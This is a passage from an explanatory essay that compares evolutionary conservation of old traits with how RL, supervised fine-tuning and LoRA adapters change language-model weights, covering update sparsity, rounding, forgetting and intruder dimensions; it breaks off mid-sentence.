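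The model nevertheless kept improving. The algorithm averages all 30 changes, adding those that scored above the group's average and subtracting those that scored below, so even failures provide information about which way to go. Most of the resulting movement is still useless. By Dailey and colleagues' formula, for a model of this size each unit of movement in the right direction comes with about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions, and *Hyper-ES* (2026) shows that this drift builds up over many steps. An asexual lineage can't average its failures this way, so if all the offspring are less fit than their parent, the lineage has to wait for a better mutation.

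### What protects the old parts of an organism

A mutation that would improve one trait often fails to spread because it also affects other traits (pleiotropy) and selection acts on its total effect. Fisher's model assumes the extreme case, in which every mutation affects every trait. Biologists call the resulting slowdown in adaptation the "cost of complexity".

Pleiotropy, where one gene affects several traits, may constrain evolution less in real organisms than the theory suggests. *The genetic architecture of repeated local adaptation to climate* cites evidence from mice, nematodes and yeast that genes affecting more traits also tend to have a larger effect on each one, which may make up for some of the constraint. Genes repeatedly involved in stickleback adaptation to new conditions are more pleiotropic than average. So pleiotropy makes it harder to change one trait alone, but it doesn't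 stop a gene from evolving, and a gene with broad effects can be useful when many traits need to change together.

Development also constrains evolution, because a body grows in stages and later stages depend on what earlier ones produced. Cisek argues that this is why the early embryos of different species look so similar. A mutation that acts early is likely to upset something that later development relies on, so selection rarely favors such mutations. A mutation that acts late has less to disturb, so evolution has some tendency to add to the end of a process instead of rewriting the beginning. This tendency is about the closest biology comes to the popular picture of layers.

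Every intermediate animal must also survive and reproduce. Evolution can't put a brain out of use while rebuilding it, as engineers can with a machine. While the approach circuit was developing out of the escape circuit, for instance, each generation still had to get away from predators. A better arrangement may be out of reach if every route to it passes through animals that can't survive. Small populations can get through slightly worse intermediates by chance, and gene duplication offers another way around the problem, as Jacob described.

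None of this protects the physical structure of an old part. A gene can change completely as long as something still does its job, and the job itself is protected only while it matters for survival.

### What protects the old parts of a network

Sharing is as common in neural networks as in genomes, since the same weights contribute to many abilities. Gan and Isola found some evidence of this when they tested 500 random changes on seven tasks, including math, coding, story writing and chemistry. The changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others, and this pattern was stronger in larger models. Their summary measure is one minus the average correlation between tasks, so it can also be high when success on one task is largely unrelated to success on another. That is weaker evidence of sharing than direct interference, but either way few of the changes helped with everything.

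Sharing genes or weights among abilities has nearly the opposite effect in the two processes. In an animal, a mutation that improves one trait and ruins another lowers fitness, so selection tends to remove it and the old trait survives. During fine-tuning, a similar side effect counts against a change only if it raises the error on the current training data. If developers train a model only on coding problems, a change that improves its coding may also damage its Portuguese. That damage doesn't raise the error, so gradient descent does nothing to avoid it. Shared weights protect an old ability when the new task also needs it, but otherwise sharing exposes the ability to damage. For example, a model learning to write legal summaries will probably keep its grammar, because bad grammar would raise its error.

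A weight that has no influence on the current task has a gradient of zero, so the gradient step doesn't change it. But some training setups also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which slowly erodes even the unused ones.

Fine-tuning has no close equivalent of the constraint that development places on evolution. A network's early layers feed its later ones, so changing an early layer can disrupt everything after it. But all the layers are present from the start, and gradient descent can adjust them together. If one step changes an early layer in a way that disrupts a later one, the next gradient is calculated from the changed network and includes a correction for the later layer. An embryo with a mutation that alters an early stage of development gets no matching mutation to correct the later stages.

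Most of the remaining protection comes from developers' choices. They usually fine-tune with a smaller step size than in pretraining, and for many fewer steps. This gives the weights less opportunity to move, though how far they actually move has to be measured. A small step size limits the total change regardless of what is worth keeping.

In RL, developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Training then aims to maximize

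$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right),$$

where R is the score, π_θ gives the current model's probabilities for possible answers, and π_ref gives the starting model's. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and β sets how heavily that counts. Gan and Isola note that one can see such training as reweighting behaviors that the pretrained model already had. An answer that the starting model would almost never have given has to earn a high score to be worth the penalty.

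This is the closest thing in training to a general force for conservation, and it works differently from anything in evolution. It applies to outputs, so the weights may change freely if the answers stay similar. It also favors whatever the starting model did, useful or not, whereas selection preserves an old trait only while the trait contributes to fitness. It covers only the prompts in the training run, so a model could keep its old answers on those prompts and change a great deal on others.

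Unlike an evolving animal, a network in training doesn't have to survive at every stage. Its performance can get worse for a while, and developers can keep going or return to a saved copy. Only the version they release has to work. In principle, this allows training to take routes that evolution can't. But gradient descent, like evolution, makes small changes to what is already there, and it has no way to head towards a better arrangement that can be reached only through a much worse one. When networks do pass through worse states, it is mostly because of noisy gradients, steps that are too large, or a change of task. Cisek's remark that each innovation must first be possible within the ancestral system therefore applies fairly well to fine-tuning too, with the base model as the ancestor.

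Networks are least protected against catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities that are absent from the current training data. Animals in every generation must find food and do whatever else survival requires, so selection keeps testing the genes behind those abilities. But a stage of fine-tuning may test only a few skills throughout, so developers have to mix in older material or test for losses separately.

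### Editing a genome and editing a network

Genes and weights are different kinds of things, although the comparison so far has treated them as the same. Evolution changes a genome, from which each animal grows a new brain that then learns from experience, whereas fine-tuning changes a network that has already done most of its learning.

*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) calculates that the human genome is far too small to specify every connection in the brain. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than a thousand connections each, so at least 10¹⁴ connections in all. It takes about 37 bits to identify the neuron a connection leads to, since 2³⁷ is roughly 10¹¹, so a full wiring diagram would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 6 billion bits. Even if it did nothing but describe the brain, it would be several hundred thousand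 times too small.

A genome must therefore contain rules for wiring up a brain rather than a list of connections. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. It doesn't apply to the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, few enough for its genome to specify almost exactly. Elaborate behavior can still be innate in animals with larger brains. Some closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

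The bottleneck also helps explain why pleiotropy is so common in brains. The genome has so few bits to specify so many connections that each rule has to apply in many places. Zador's example is the visual and auditory parts of the cortex, which are wired similarly. A mutation in a shared rule will tend to affect both, so evolution has no simple way to adjust only the connections behind one habit, while gradient descent can adjust each connection separately.

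The genome's limited capacity may have benefits. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* treats the genome as a compressed version of a network's weights that loses some detail, with learning in an inner loop and evolution in an outer one. Its results suggest that the compression favors simple circuit patterns that the network can reuse and adapt when circumstances change, and that details that fit only one situation aren't passed to the next generation.

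Fine-tuning has no such filter. Zador points out that when engineers reuse a trained network for a new task, they typically start from all or most of its connections. At two bytes per weight, a common format, the largest K2-Horizon model would occupy about 760 gigabytes, roughly a thousand times as much data as the human genome contains. Each later stage of training starts from the whole model, including its accidental habits and what it learned from a handful of documents.

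Fine-tuning preserves more of what was learned in the past than evolution does, because no child inherits a parent's memories or learned habits through the genome. If evolution adds a drive, children's brains develop and learn with the old and new drives together from the beginning. A language model has already formed its habits when RL begins, and training on the new objective has to start from them. Gradient descent can change any of these old habits directly, but it starts with far more of them than evolution does, so it is less obvious that a fine-tuned network will be more unified than an animal.

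### Byrnes's case against the evolution analogy

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes also uses the difference between a genome and a trained brain to object to comparing AI development with evolution. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as humans across a wide range of tasks. In the analogy as he defines it, people write a simple outer algorithm that searches for an inner one. The outer algorithm does most of the design work, so people may have no idea how the result works. The inner algorithm is the AGI by itself, just as a person can think without waiting for evolution to produce another generation. Byrnes doubts that AGI will come about in a way that fits this whole description, though he finds some of its parts plausible separately.

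One of his reasons is that people have always designed learning algorithms themselves. These algorithms suit human design, he argues, because they rest on fairly simple principles and take a long time to run. A human brain needs years to acquire a common-sense understanding of the world. If each trial of a new learning algorithm took even a few months, researchers would look at each result, form a theory about what went wrong and rewrite the code, rather than let an automatic search run thousands of trials.

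That is why he prefers to compare the genome with code. Like Zador, he contrasts the small genome with the brain's huge number of synapses, and he concludes that people learn almost all their knowledge after birth. He later acknowledged that the number of synapses overstates what a brain stores, since 100 trillion synapses in a regular grid would hold no information, but he thought his conclusion held even under very cautious assumptions.

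Readers challenged several parts of this. One cited research in which automated searches discovered learning algorithms, including temporal-difference learning, a standard RL method. Byrnes replied that the researchers had deliberately set up a search space that included that method. He estimated that the search contributed at most 104 bits, on top of what were probably thousands of lines of human code.

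Another reader argued that training shapes the large-scale structure of a network much as evolution shaped the brain's, for example by turning some layers into a visual system and others into a language system. On this view, the two processes are similar in what they determine, whether or not training works through anything like a genome.

A commenter whom Byrnes addresses as Rohin raised the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt with no change to its weights. Nobody coded that ability. Gradient descent produced it, as evolution produced the human ability to learn, so gradient descent looks like evolution. Byrnes answered that a model can't build up a large body of new knowledge this way without changing its weights. His answer has become less convincing since 2021, because models with fixed weights can now work through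 much longer and harder problems than GPT-3 could. But the difference he pointed out is still real, since people's brains keep changing as they work.

Rohin also thought evolution was a good example of how a system can end up with goals other than the ones it was selected for, but a poor guide to how people will build AGI. Byrnes said his essay concerned only how people will build it. The layering argument needs the analogy to hold in both respects, since it predicts an AI's goals from the way people make it. So someone could accept evolution as a warning that training may produce unintended goals and still reject the claim that those goals will accumulate in stages.

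If Byrnes's preferred comparison is right, the counterpart to human drives would be in the part of the system that computes rewards. He expects AGI developers to write this part themselves, starting with whatever is easy and adjusting it by trial and error. Rewards that pull in different directions at once, as with the thirsty antelope, could then cause conflicts even in a system with only one stage of training. Pope makes a related argument in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, where he attributes the rapid rise of human capabilities to circumstances peculiar to evolution, which AI training needn't repeat.

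Zador thinks the training of a network has to do the work of both evolution and learning, and he suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for it as "supervised learning". Byrnes considers a system that starts with a large store of ready-made knowledge and then extends it. He says nature offers no precedent, because animals are born with instincts and abilities but no knowledge in this sense. A base model about to undergo fine-tuning has such a store, so neither the evolution of brains nor the education of a child is a reliable guide to how fine-tuning will change it.

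## How much of a network does full fine-tuning rewrite?

Full-parameter fine-tuning allows every weight to change, but the number found to change depends heavily on how researchers count. Early counts suggested that reinforcement learning (RL) leaves most of a network unchanged. Later work found that RL moves almost every weight, but usually by too little to show up in the number format used to store the model. Neither result reliably predicts which old abilities the network keeps.

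### The first counts

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared publicly released models before and after each stage of fine-tuning. They calculated the share of weights that stayed the same, which they call update sparsity, ignoring changes of 0.00001 or less. RL left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15%. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained directly from a base model with more than 8,000 steps of RL, kept 86.0% of its weights unchanged.

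They defined RL broadly, to include direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods, which usually learn from a fixed collection of better and worse answers. For the four models that trained on their own outputs, the range was 68.5% to 86.0%, still far above SFT.

RL changed nearly every weight matrix in the network to a similar extent, except in the normalization layers, which keep signals at a steady scale and hardly changed. If the changes had been concentrated in a few layers, they would have looked more like a new part. The changes also differed in rank from those made by LoRA. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it, and LoRA deliberately keeps that number small. In the four models that the team checked, the average rank of RL's changes was more than 99% of the maximum, so RL wasn't simply doing what a low-rank adapter does.

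The team then repeated the training from the same starting model, but let only the weights that had changed the first time change again. With DPO, 94.0% of the weights matched those from the original run, and with an RL method called PRIME, 90.5% did. At a looser tolerance of 0.0001, all the weights matched. The restricted models also performed at least as well as the originals. On a set of 500 math problems, the restricted PRIME model scored 72.2% and the original 69.8%.

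On these figures, RL looks rather like accretion, since it changes a minority of weights scattered through a mostly old network. The difference from SFT came less from RL itself than from the training data. When Mukherjee and colleagues used SFT on correct answers the model had produced, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same. DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. A penalty for drifting from the starting model made almost no difference, with 69.8% unchanged with it and 68.8% without it. They concluded that a model needs to change less when it learns from text it was already likely to generate.

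### How rounding hides small changes

Most of the models in these comparisons store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory by storing numbers less precisely. It has 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the gaps are wider for larger numbers. Between 1 and 2 the gap is about 0.008, and between 8 and 16 it is 0.0625. If a weight changes by less than about half a gap, it rounds back to its old value.

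Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, give a rule of thumb: a weight w must move by about |w|/256 to register. Training rarely moves a weight that far in one step. Developers generally use an optimizer called Adam, which divides each weight's recent average gradient by its typical size. The resulting step is therefore close to the learning rate (the step size that developers choose) whether the gradient is large or small. A typical learning rate in RL is 0.000003. For a weight of 0.02, the calculation is

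$$\frac{0.02}{256} \approx 0.00008, \qquad \frac{0.00008}{0.000003} \approx 26.$$

By the rule, the weight therefore needs about 26 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes. This is a slight overestimate for this weight, because the gap between stored values around 0.02 is about 0.00012, and moving half that gap, 0.00006, takes roughly 20 steps. If the steps keep reversing direction, the stored value may never change.

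In the usual setup, rounding hides these small steps but doesn't discard them. The training software keeps a second copy of the weights in float32, a much more precise format, and rounds it to bfloat16 each time the model runs. Small steps add up in the precise copy until they are large enough to change the rounded weights. Some developers save memory by keeping only the bfloat16 weights, and then the small steps are lost. A weight of 0.02 can receive a thousand steps of 0.000003 and still be 0.02.

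This loss affects training. In *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) varied how many of a model's blocks (groups of layers) they trained and looked for the best learning rate. With a precise copy, the best rate for training four times as many blocks was about a quarter as high. Without one, the rate should drop only by about half, because rounding cancels more of the steps at lower rates. They found the same pattern in SFT, DPO and RL, so the effect of rounding isn't limited to RL.

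### What the revised counts found

Miahi and Belilovsky measured gradients and weight changes in five models during RL. About 99% of the gradients were non-zero at each step, yet about 99% of the weights had the same bfloat16 value afterward. At their learning rate, a single step is likely to change only the stored values of weights smaller than about 0.0008, and roughly 95% to 98% of the weights were larger than that.

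Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, compared several number formats during one RL run on a 30-billion-weight model. The figures are averages for a single update, not for the whole run:

| Number format | Weights unchanged by an update |
|---|---|
| float32 | 0.54% |
| float16 | 97.57% |
| bfloat16 | 99.39% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 99.93% |

The same training therefore changed almost all of the weights or almost none of them, depending on the number format. Consistent with this, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated a whole RL run in float32 and got a model that performed identically but had no update sparsity.

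The fixed tolerance in the first counts also missed some changes to small weights. A weight of 0.001 can move to the next bfloat16 value by changing less than 0.00001, which the test counts as no change. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scaled the tolerance to the size of each weight and found that RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged.

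Two of their models also appear in *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used the fixed tolerance, so we can see how much the choice of test matters. For DeepScaleR, a small model trained on math, the unchanged share is 77% with the fixed tolerance and 54% with the scaled one. For DeepCoder, trained on programming, the shares are 70% and 46%.

Zhu and colleagues also raised the learning rate, which should push more changes past the rounding threshold. Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. This is strong evidence against the idea that RL leaves most weights unchanged because they receive no gradient.

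Part of the original finding still holds. Mukherjee and colleagues froze the weights that seemed not to change and lost no performance. When Shenfeld and colleagues recorded every tiny change, performance did not improve. These tiny changes therefore seem to contribute little to the new skill. The perfect match between the restricted and unrestricted models is less impressive, though, because at a tolerance of 0.0001, a weight of 0.01 can move to the next bfloat16 value, about 0.00006 away, and still count as identical.

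### Size and direction of the changes

RL and SFT still differ once rounding is taken into account. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that the overall size of the weight changes was ten to a hundred times larger for SFT than for RL. SFT also noticeably changed the numbers that represent tokens at the network's input, while RL barely changed them.

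Direction matters as well as size. Researchers can split any weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each piece responds to one pattern in its input (v) by producing one pattern in its output (u), with strength σ. The pieces with the largest σ are the matrix's dominant directions, which account for much of its output. Zhu and colleagues found that RL hardly rotated these directions or changed their strengths, while SFT altered both considerably more. This was true even for two versions of a 14-billion-weight model with similar math performance.

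Zhu and colleagues also identified the individual weights that matter most to the dominant directions, and found that RL changed these less often than expected by chance. Rounding may explain some of this, since these weights tend to be large and small changes to large weights are more easily rounded away. A training experiment gives better evidence. When they restricted RL to the weights behind the dominant directions, the model learned poorly. When they froze the large weights among them and trained the other 70% or so of the network, the results were close to those of ordinary RL.

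Cai and colleagues applied the same decomposition to the change RL makes to each matrix. They kept only the strongest direction of each change, scaled it up to the size of the whole change and added it to the base model. On average, this recovered more than 99% of the improvement in reasoning. The procedure didn't work for SFT, which needed many more directions. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) reports that the strongest direction's share of the change grows early in RL training and is larger still with LoRA.

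This is compatible with the finding that RL's changes have nearly full rank, because rank counts every direction equally, however weak it is. If 99% of a change lies in one direction and the rest is spread thinly over thousands of others, the matrix can still have full rank. Mukherjee and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that all those directions affect the model's behavior. But Cai and colleagues tested only reasoning, so the weaker directions might affect other behavior.

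### Do separate RL runs make the same changes?

If RL always changed a particular part of the network, that part might be something like a module for learning new behavior. Zhu and colleagues looked for such a part by comparing five models that different developers had trained from the same starting point with different data and methods. For each pair, they divided the number of weights that changed in both models by the number that changed in either. The result was about 0.58 in the layer they report in detail, compared with roughly 0.43 for randomly placed changes. In every model, the changes also formed stripes along particular rows or columns of the matrices.

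Wu and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They compared the changes in pairs of RL models layer by layer and found them nearly orthogonal (at right angles), so moving the network in one model's direction brings it almost no closer to the other. Different developers or models can't easily explain the disagreement, because both studies used the same starting model and included DeepScaleR.

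Both results can hold because the first concerns which weights changed and the second concerns how they changed. Suppose that a network has four weights. One run changes them by (+1, +1, 0, 0) and another by (+1, −1, 0, 0). The runs changed exactly the same weights, but the two changes are orthogonal:

$$(1)(1) + (1)(-1) + 0 + 0 = 0.$$

In a real network, the changes are nearly orthogonal whenever the weights that moved in the same direction roughly balance those that moved in opposite directions. The positions also overlapped only moderately more than they would by chance.

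Zhu and colleagues argue that the structure left by pretraining steers RL toward changing weights in certain positions. To test this, they rotated the weights of two layers in a way that left the network's outputs unchanged, then ran RL again. In those layers, the overlap between the weights changed in this run and those changed in an ordinary run fell to the level of chance, while elsewhere it stayed high. The result fits their explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that small weights register changes more easily. Separate runs would then overlap on small weights even if pretraining didn't steer RL, and rotating a layer changes which of its weights are small. Zhu and colleagues answer part of this objection by pointing out that the training software keeps its running totals in float32, so rounding alone shouldn't determine where training makes the larger changes.

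The orthogonality makes RL-trained models harder to merge. Developers sometimes combine fine-tuned models by averaging their weights. When Wu and colleagues merged two SFT models, the result beat the two models' average score on grade-school math. Two RL models did worse after merging, whichever standard method the team used. But the K2-Horizon developers merged five RL-trained copies, so the problem doesn't always rule out merging.

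For the layering argument, these results suggest that RL doesn't add the same part in the same place each time. Runs from the same starting model also end up with different weights, which suggests some path dependence. The resulting models needn't differ in their goals or even their behavior, because very different weights can compute nearly the same thing.

### What the network forgets

Researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities through later training, since at least 1989, and it remains a problem for large language models. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how much forgetting RL and SFT cause. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight language model on math, science questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, factual knowledge and programming. They also trained a 7-billion-weight robot-control model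 to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. Since a model could forget less because it learned less, they trained dozens of models under different settings and compared RL and SFT at equal performance on the new task. Models trained with RL kept their old abilities almost intact, while those trained with SFT consistently lost some. In math, even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp loss of old abilities.

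Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measurement that would predict the amount of forgetting regardless of the training method. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs on the new task. Developers often penalize this kind of divergence in RL, but in these experiments RL stayed close to the original model without such a penalty.

### Why RL stays closer to the original model

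Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation, which they call RL's Razor, is that RL is on-policy, meaning the model trains on its own current outputs. RL can reward only answers the model produces, so it mostly makes existing good answers more common. SFT pulls the model toward the answers in the dataset, even if the model would hardly ever have given them.

Suppose that a model answers a question in one of several ways. It gives correct answer A 40% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and wrong answers the remaining 50%. Dropping the wrong answers and keeping the proportions of the correct ones gives 80% A and 20% B. The KL divergence of this new distribution from the old one is

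$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.4} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} = \ln 2 \approx 0.69.$$

No other distribution that is always correct has a smaller divergence. Training on a dataset in which every example uses answer B would also make the model always correct, but the divergence would be ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30. Under simplifying assumptions, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges on the closest always-correct solution the model can represent. Their proof, like this example, uses the divergence from the new model to the old, but the best predictor of forgetting is the divergence from the old model to the new.

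A small image-recognition experiment tested the explanation more directly. The network had to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and any digit of the right kind counted as correct, so many different labelings were perfect. It could label a picture of a 4, for example, as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The team measured how much the network forgot about recognizing clothes, which it had learned earlier. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language-model experiments. When the team used SFT with the perfect labeling closest to the original network's outputs, the network forgot even less than one trained with RL.

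SFT can therefore cause as little forgetting as RL, or less, if its examples are close enough to what the model already does, much as SFT on a model's own answers left most of its stored weights unchanged. On the science task, RL caused less forgetting because the model learned from its own outputs, rather than because RL also makes wrong answers less likely. A version of RL that learned only from correct answers caused about as little forgetting as ordinary RL, while a method that used wrong answers from another model caused about as much as SFT.

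*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) suggests one way SFT can do damage even when every example is correct. In a simple mathematical model of classification, SFT also learns the examples' style, such as a preference for one correct wording over another. Fitting that preference can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. An idealized form of RL avoids this because it rewards all correct wordings equally.

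### Exceptions to RL's Razor

Later experiments found more forgetting under RL. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that standard RL still caused catastrophic forgetting in models that handle both images and text as they learned a series of reasoning tasks. The paper attributes this to drift on earlier tasks, whereas developers measure drift on the current one. Penalizing an estimate of the drift on earlier tasks reduced the forgetting.

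*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) found that models that drift equally far can forget different amounts. One model was trained with SFT, and another learned from a teacher model on its own outputs. Their output distributions drifted almost exactly the same distance, but the first kept 83% of its earlier performance and the second kept 95%. An RL run drifted about as far and forgot almost nothing, though it also learned little, with its score on grade-school math rising from 44.8% to 47.2%. The experiments were small and used a different measure of drift from Shenfeld and colleagues', so they don't refute the link with KL divergence, but they suggest that a single measure of distance won't always be enough to predict forgetting.

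RL's Razor is therefore best understood as a tendency. Shenfeld and colleagues tested only moderately sized models, and they don't know why a larger shift on the new task damages old abilities. They also measured skills rather than drives. If on-policy training preserves old behavior because it stays close to the original model, there is no obvious reason it would preserve useful skills but discard unwanted habits. Low forgetting could then support the layering argument, because more of what the model learned in pretraining would remain after RL.

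### Why the number of changed weights is misleading

In a count of changed parameters, a change of one part in a million counts the same as a complete reversal. The result can also go from nearly 0% to nearly 100% with a different number format, even when the training is the same. Counts for RL and SFT are comparable only if the learning rates are similar, because larger steps cross the rounding threshold more often.

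Measuring the size of the changes solves some of these problems but doesn't predict forgetting well. In the digit experiment, three measures of how far the weights moved accounted for only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting. Some networks that changed a great deal forgot much less than others that changed only a little.

The rotations that Zhu and colleagues used show why. They can change nearly every number in a matrix without affecting what the network does, because a matching change elsewhere cancels the effect. A count of changed weights would make the rotated part look almost entirely new, even though the network has lost no abilities. But a small change to weights that many abilities share could disrupt all of them.

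Testing the old behavior directly is more informative, but a failed test doesn't show whether training deleted the ability or only suppressed it.

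## Do adapters and low-rank updates really add a separate part?

An adapter is a small set of new weights that developers train while the old ones stay frozen. It is a separate part in the sense that developers can store it in its own file and remove it later. But it changes the signals that pass through the old network, so it doesn't operate separately. In supervised training, the most common kind of adapter can disturb a network's dominant directions more than full fine-tuning does.

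### Bottleneck adapters

*Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019) presents an early adapter for language models and tests it on BERT. At each layer, BERT represents a token as a list of numbers. The adapter compresses that list into a much shorter one, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result to the original length and adds it to the original list. The short list, called the bottleneck, keeps the number of new weights small.

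Each layer of BERT received two of these adapters. Their weights start close to zero, so at first the network behaves almost exactly as before. Training then changes the adapters, the small normalization layers and the output layer, while the large weight matrices stay frozen.

On GLUE, a collection of language tests, BERT with adapters scored 80.0 on average, compared with 80.4 after full fine-tuning. Each task's adapters added 3.6% to the number of weights, so handling all nine tasks took the equivalent of 1.3 copies of BERT, while full fine-tuning would have required nine. Learning a new task couldn't damage an earlier one, because each task had its own adapters and the weights the tasks shared never changed.

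Houlsby and colleagues then removed some of the trained adapters to find out which ones mattered. Removing them from any single layer lowered performance by at most 2%. With all of them removed, the network did no better than always giving the most common answer. The new skill therefore depended on many small adjustments throughout the network rather than on one added module. The test doesn't show that BERT had lost anything, though, because the output layer had been trained on the adjusted signals and no longer received them.

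### How LoRA works

LoRA adds its new weights alongside an existing matrix instead of inserting new steps between layers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the method at Microsoft. If a frozen matrix W turns an input x into Wx, LoRA changes the output to

$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx.$$

The matrix A reduces the input to r numbers, and B expands those r numbers to the size of the output. Developers choose the rank r, which is usually small, and a constant α that scales the addition. A starts with random values and B starts at zero, so BA is zero and the network initially behaves exactly as before.

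Only one of the two matrices can start at zero. Let G be the gradient that full fine-tuning would use for W. The gradients for the new matrices are

$$\nabla_B = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,G A^{\top}, \qquad \nabla_A = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^{\top} G.$$

If A and B were both zero, both gradients would be zero and training would never begin. With B at zero and A random, the first step changes only B. For plain gradient descent with step size η, it changes the combined weights by

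$$-\eta\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^{2} G A^{\top} A,$$

whereas full fine-tuning would change them by −ηG. LoRA therefore follows the part of the same gradient that fits through A. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, describe an adapter as a gradient compressor for this reason.

A low-rank update has far fewer weights than the matrix it modifies. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A and B have 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 weights each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the original number. In one GPT-3 setup, Hu and colleagues trained an adapter that took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the whole model.

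Although the adapter is small, the product BA is the same size as W, 4,096 by 4,096, so adding it normally changes every number in W. Its low rank restricts the pattern of these changes. At rank 1, every row of BA is a multiple of the same row, and at rank 16, every row is a weighted sum of the same 16 rows.

### Removable, but not independent

After training, developers can keep the adapter apart from W and swap it for another when they need a different skill. According to *S-LoRA* (2023), people had already made hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters by then. Developers can also merge the adapter into the network by calculating

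$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

and storing only W′. The merged network has no extra weights and runs as fast as the original. Subtracting the adapter gives W back, apart from rounding errors. But someone who has only W′ can't work out which part came from pretraining, because many different pairs of matrices have the same sum.

*Scaling Sparse Fine-Tuning to Large Language Models* (2024) explains that LoRA runs in parallel with the old matrix and has no nonlinear function, so the two can be merged into one matrix. A bottleneck adapter can't be merged this way and has to remain an extra step. In tests by Hu and colleagues on a version of GPT-2, this step slowed the processing of single short inputs by 20% to 30%.

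An unmerged LoRA adapter leaves the old weight matrix, W, unchanged, but W may no longer have the same effect on the network. The adapter receives the same input as W, and the next layer receives only the sum of their outputs. If W produces a 2 at some position and the adapter produces a −2, the next layer gets a 0. The adapter also depends on W, because training shaped it to correct the output of that particular matrix.

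Hu and colleagues also found signs that an adapter builds on what W already does. In one layer of GPT-3, they measured how strongly W acted along the four directions that a rank-4 adapter used. The result was 0.32, compared with 0.02 for random directions and 21.67 for W's own strongest four. The adapter's strength was 6.91, more than 20 times W's strength in the same directions. They concluded that the adapter had amplified features learned but not emphasized during pretraining, which is closer to repurposing existing features than to adding new ones.

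### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, examined what the sum of old and new weights looks like. They used the decomposition of a matrix into patterns of different strengths, and compared the output patterns, known as singular vectors, before and after fine-tuning. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors line up, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for a right angle. An intruder dimension is a singular vector y of the fine-tuned matrix that resembles none of the singular vectors x of the original:

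$$\max_i \cos(y, x_i) < \varepsilon,$$

where ε is a threshold that the researchers choose.

Despite its name, an intruder can consist entirely of original directions. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a vector that mixes all 4,096 original directions equally has a similarity of only 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, to each of them. Only the combination and its strength are new. Intruders are therefore compatible with Hu and colleagues' finding that adapters amplify weak features.

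The team studied RoBERTa, a small language model, after fine-tuning on six classification tasks. They also studied LLaMA models with 7 billion weights that other researchers had fine-tuned on math, code or instruction following. They checked the ten strongest singular vectors in each weight matrix for intruders, using a range of thresholds.

LoRA produced many intruders, in RoBERTa at ranks up to 16 and in LLaMA2 at ranks up to at least 256. Full fine-tuning produced almost none, even with thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. It made small changes to the strongest existing directions, whereas LoRA inserted new ones among them. The adapter's random starting values made little difference, and four variants of LoRA also produced intruders.

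The contrast has limits. Intruders disappeared in a LLaMA2 model trained on math with LoRA at rank 2,048, although they appeared at every rank in RoBERTa when the team used a small, fixed α. In the LLaMA2 models trained on code, LoRA and full fine-tuning had similar numbers of intruders once the count included weaker singular vectors. The test also allows some rotation, since a vector can turn by 25 degrees and still have a similarity above 0.9. Full fine-tuning can therefore turn the old directions while leaving them recognizable, which helps reconcile the result with Zhu and colleagues' finding that SFT rotates the dominant directions noticeably more than RL does.

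### What happens when researchers shrink the intruders

RoBERTa models with more intruders had usually forgotten more of what pretraining taught them. To test whether the intruders were responsible, Shuttleworth and colleagues took the strongest one in each matrix and reduced its contribution, without any further training:

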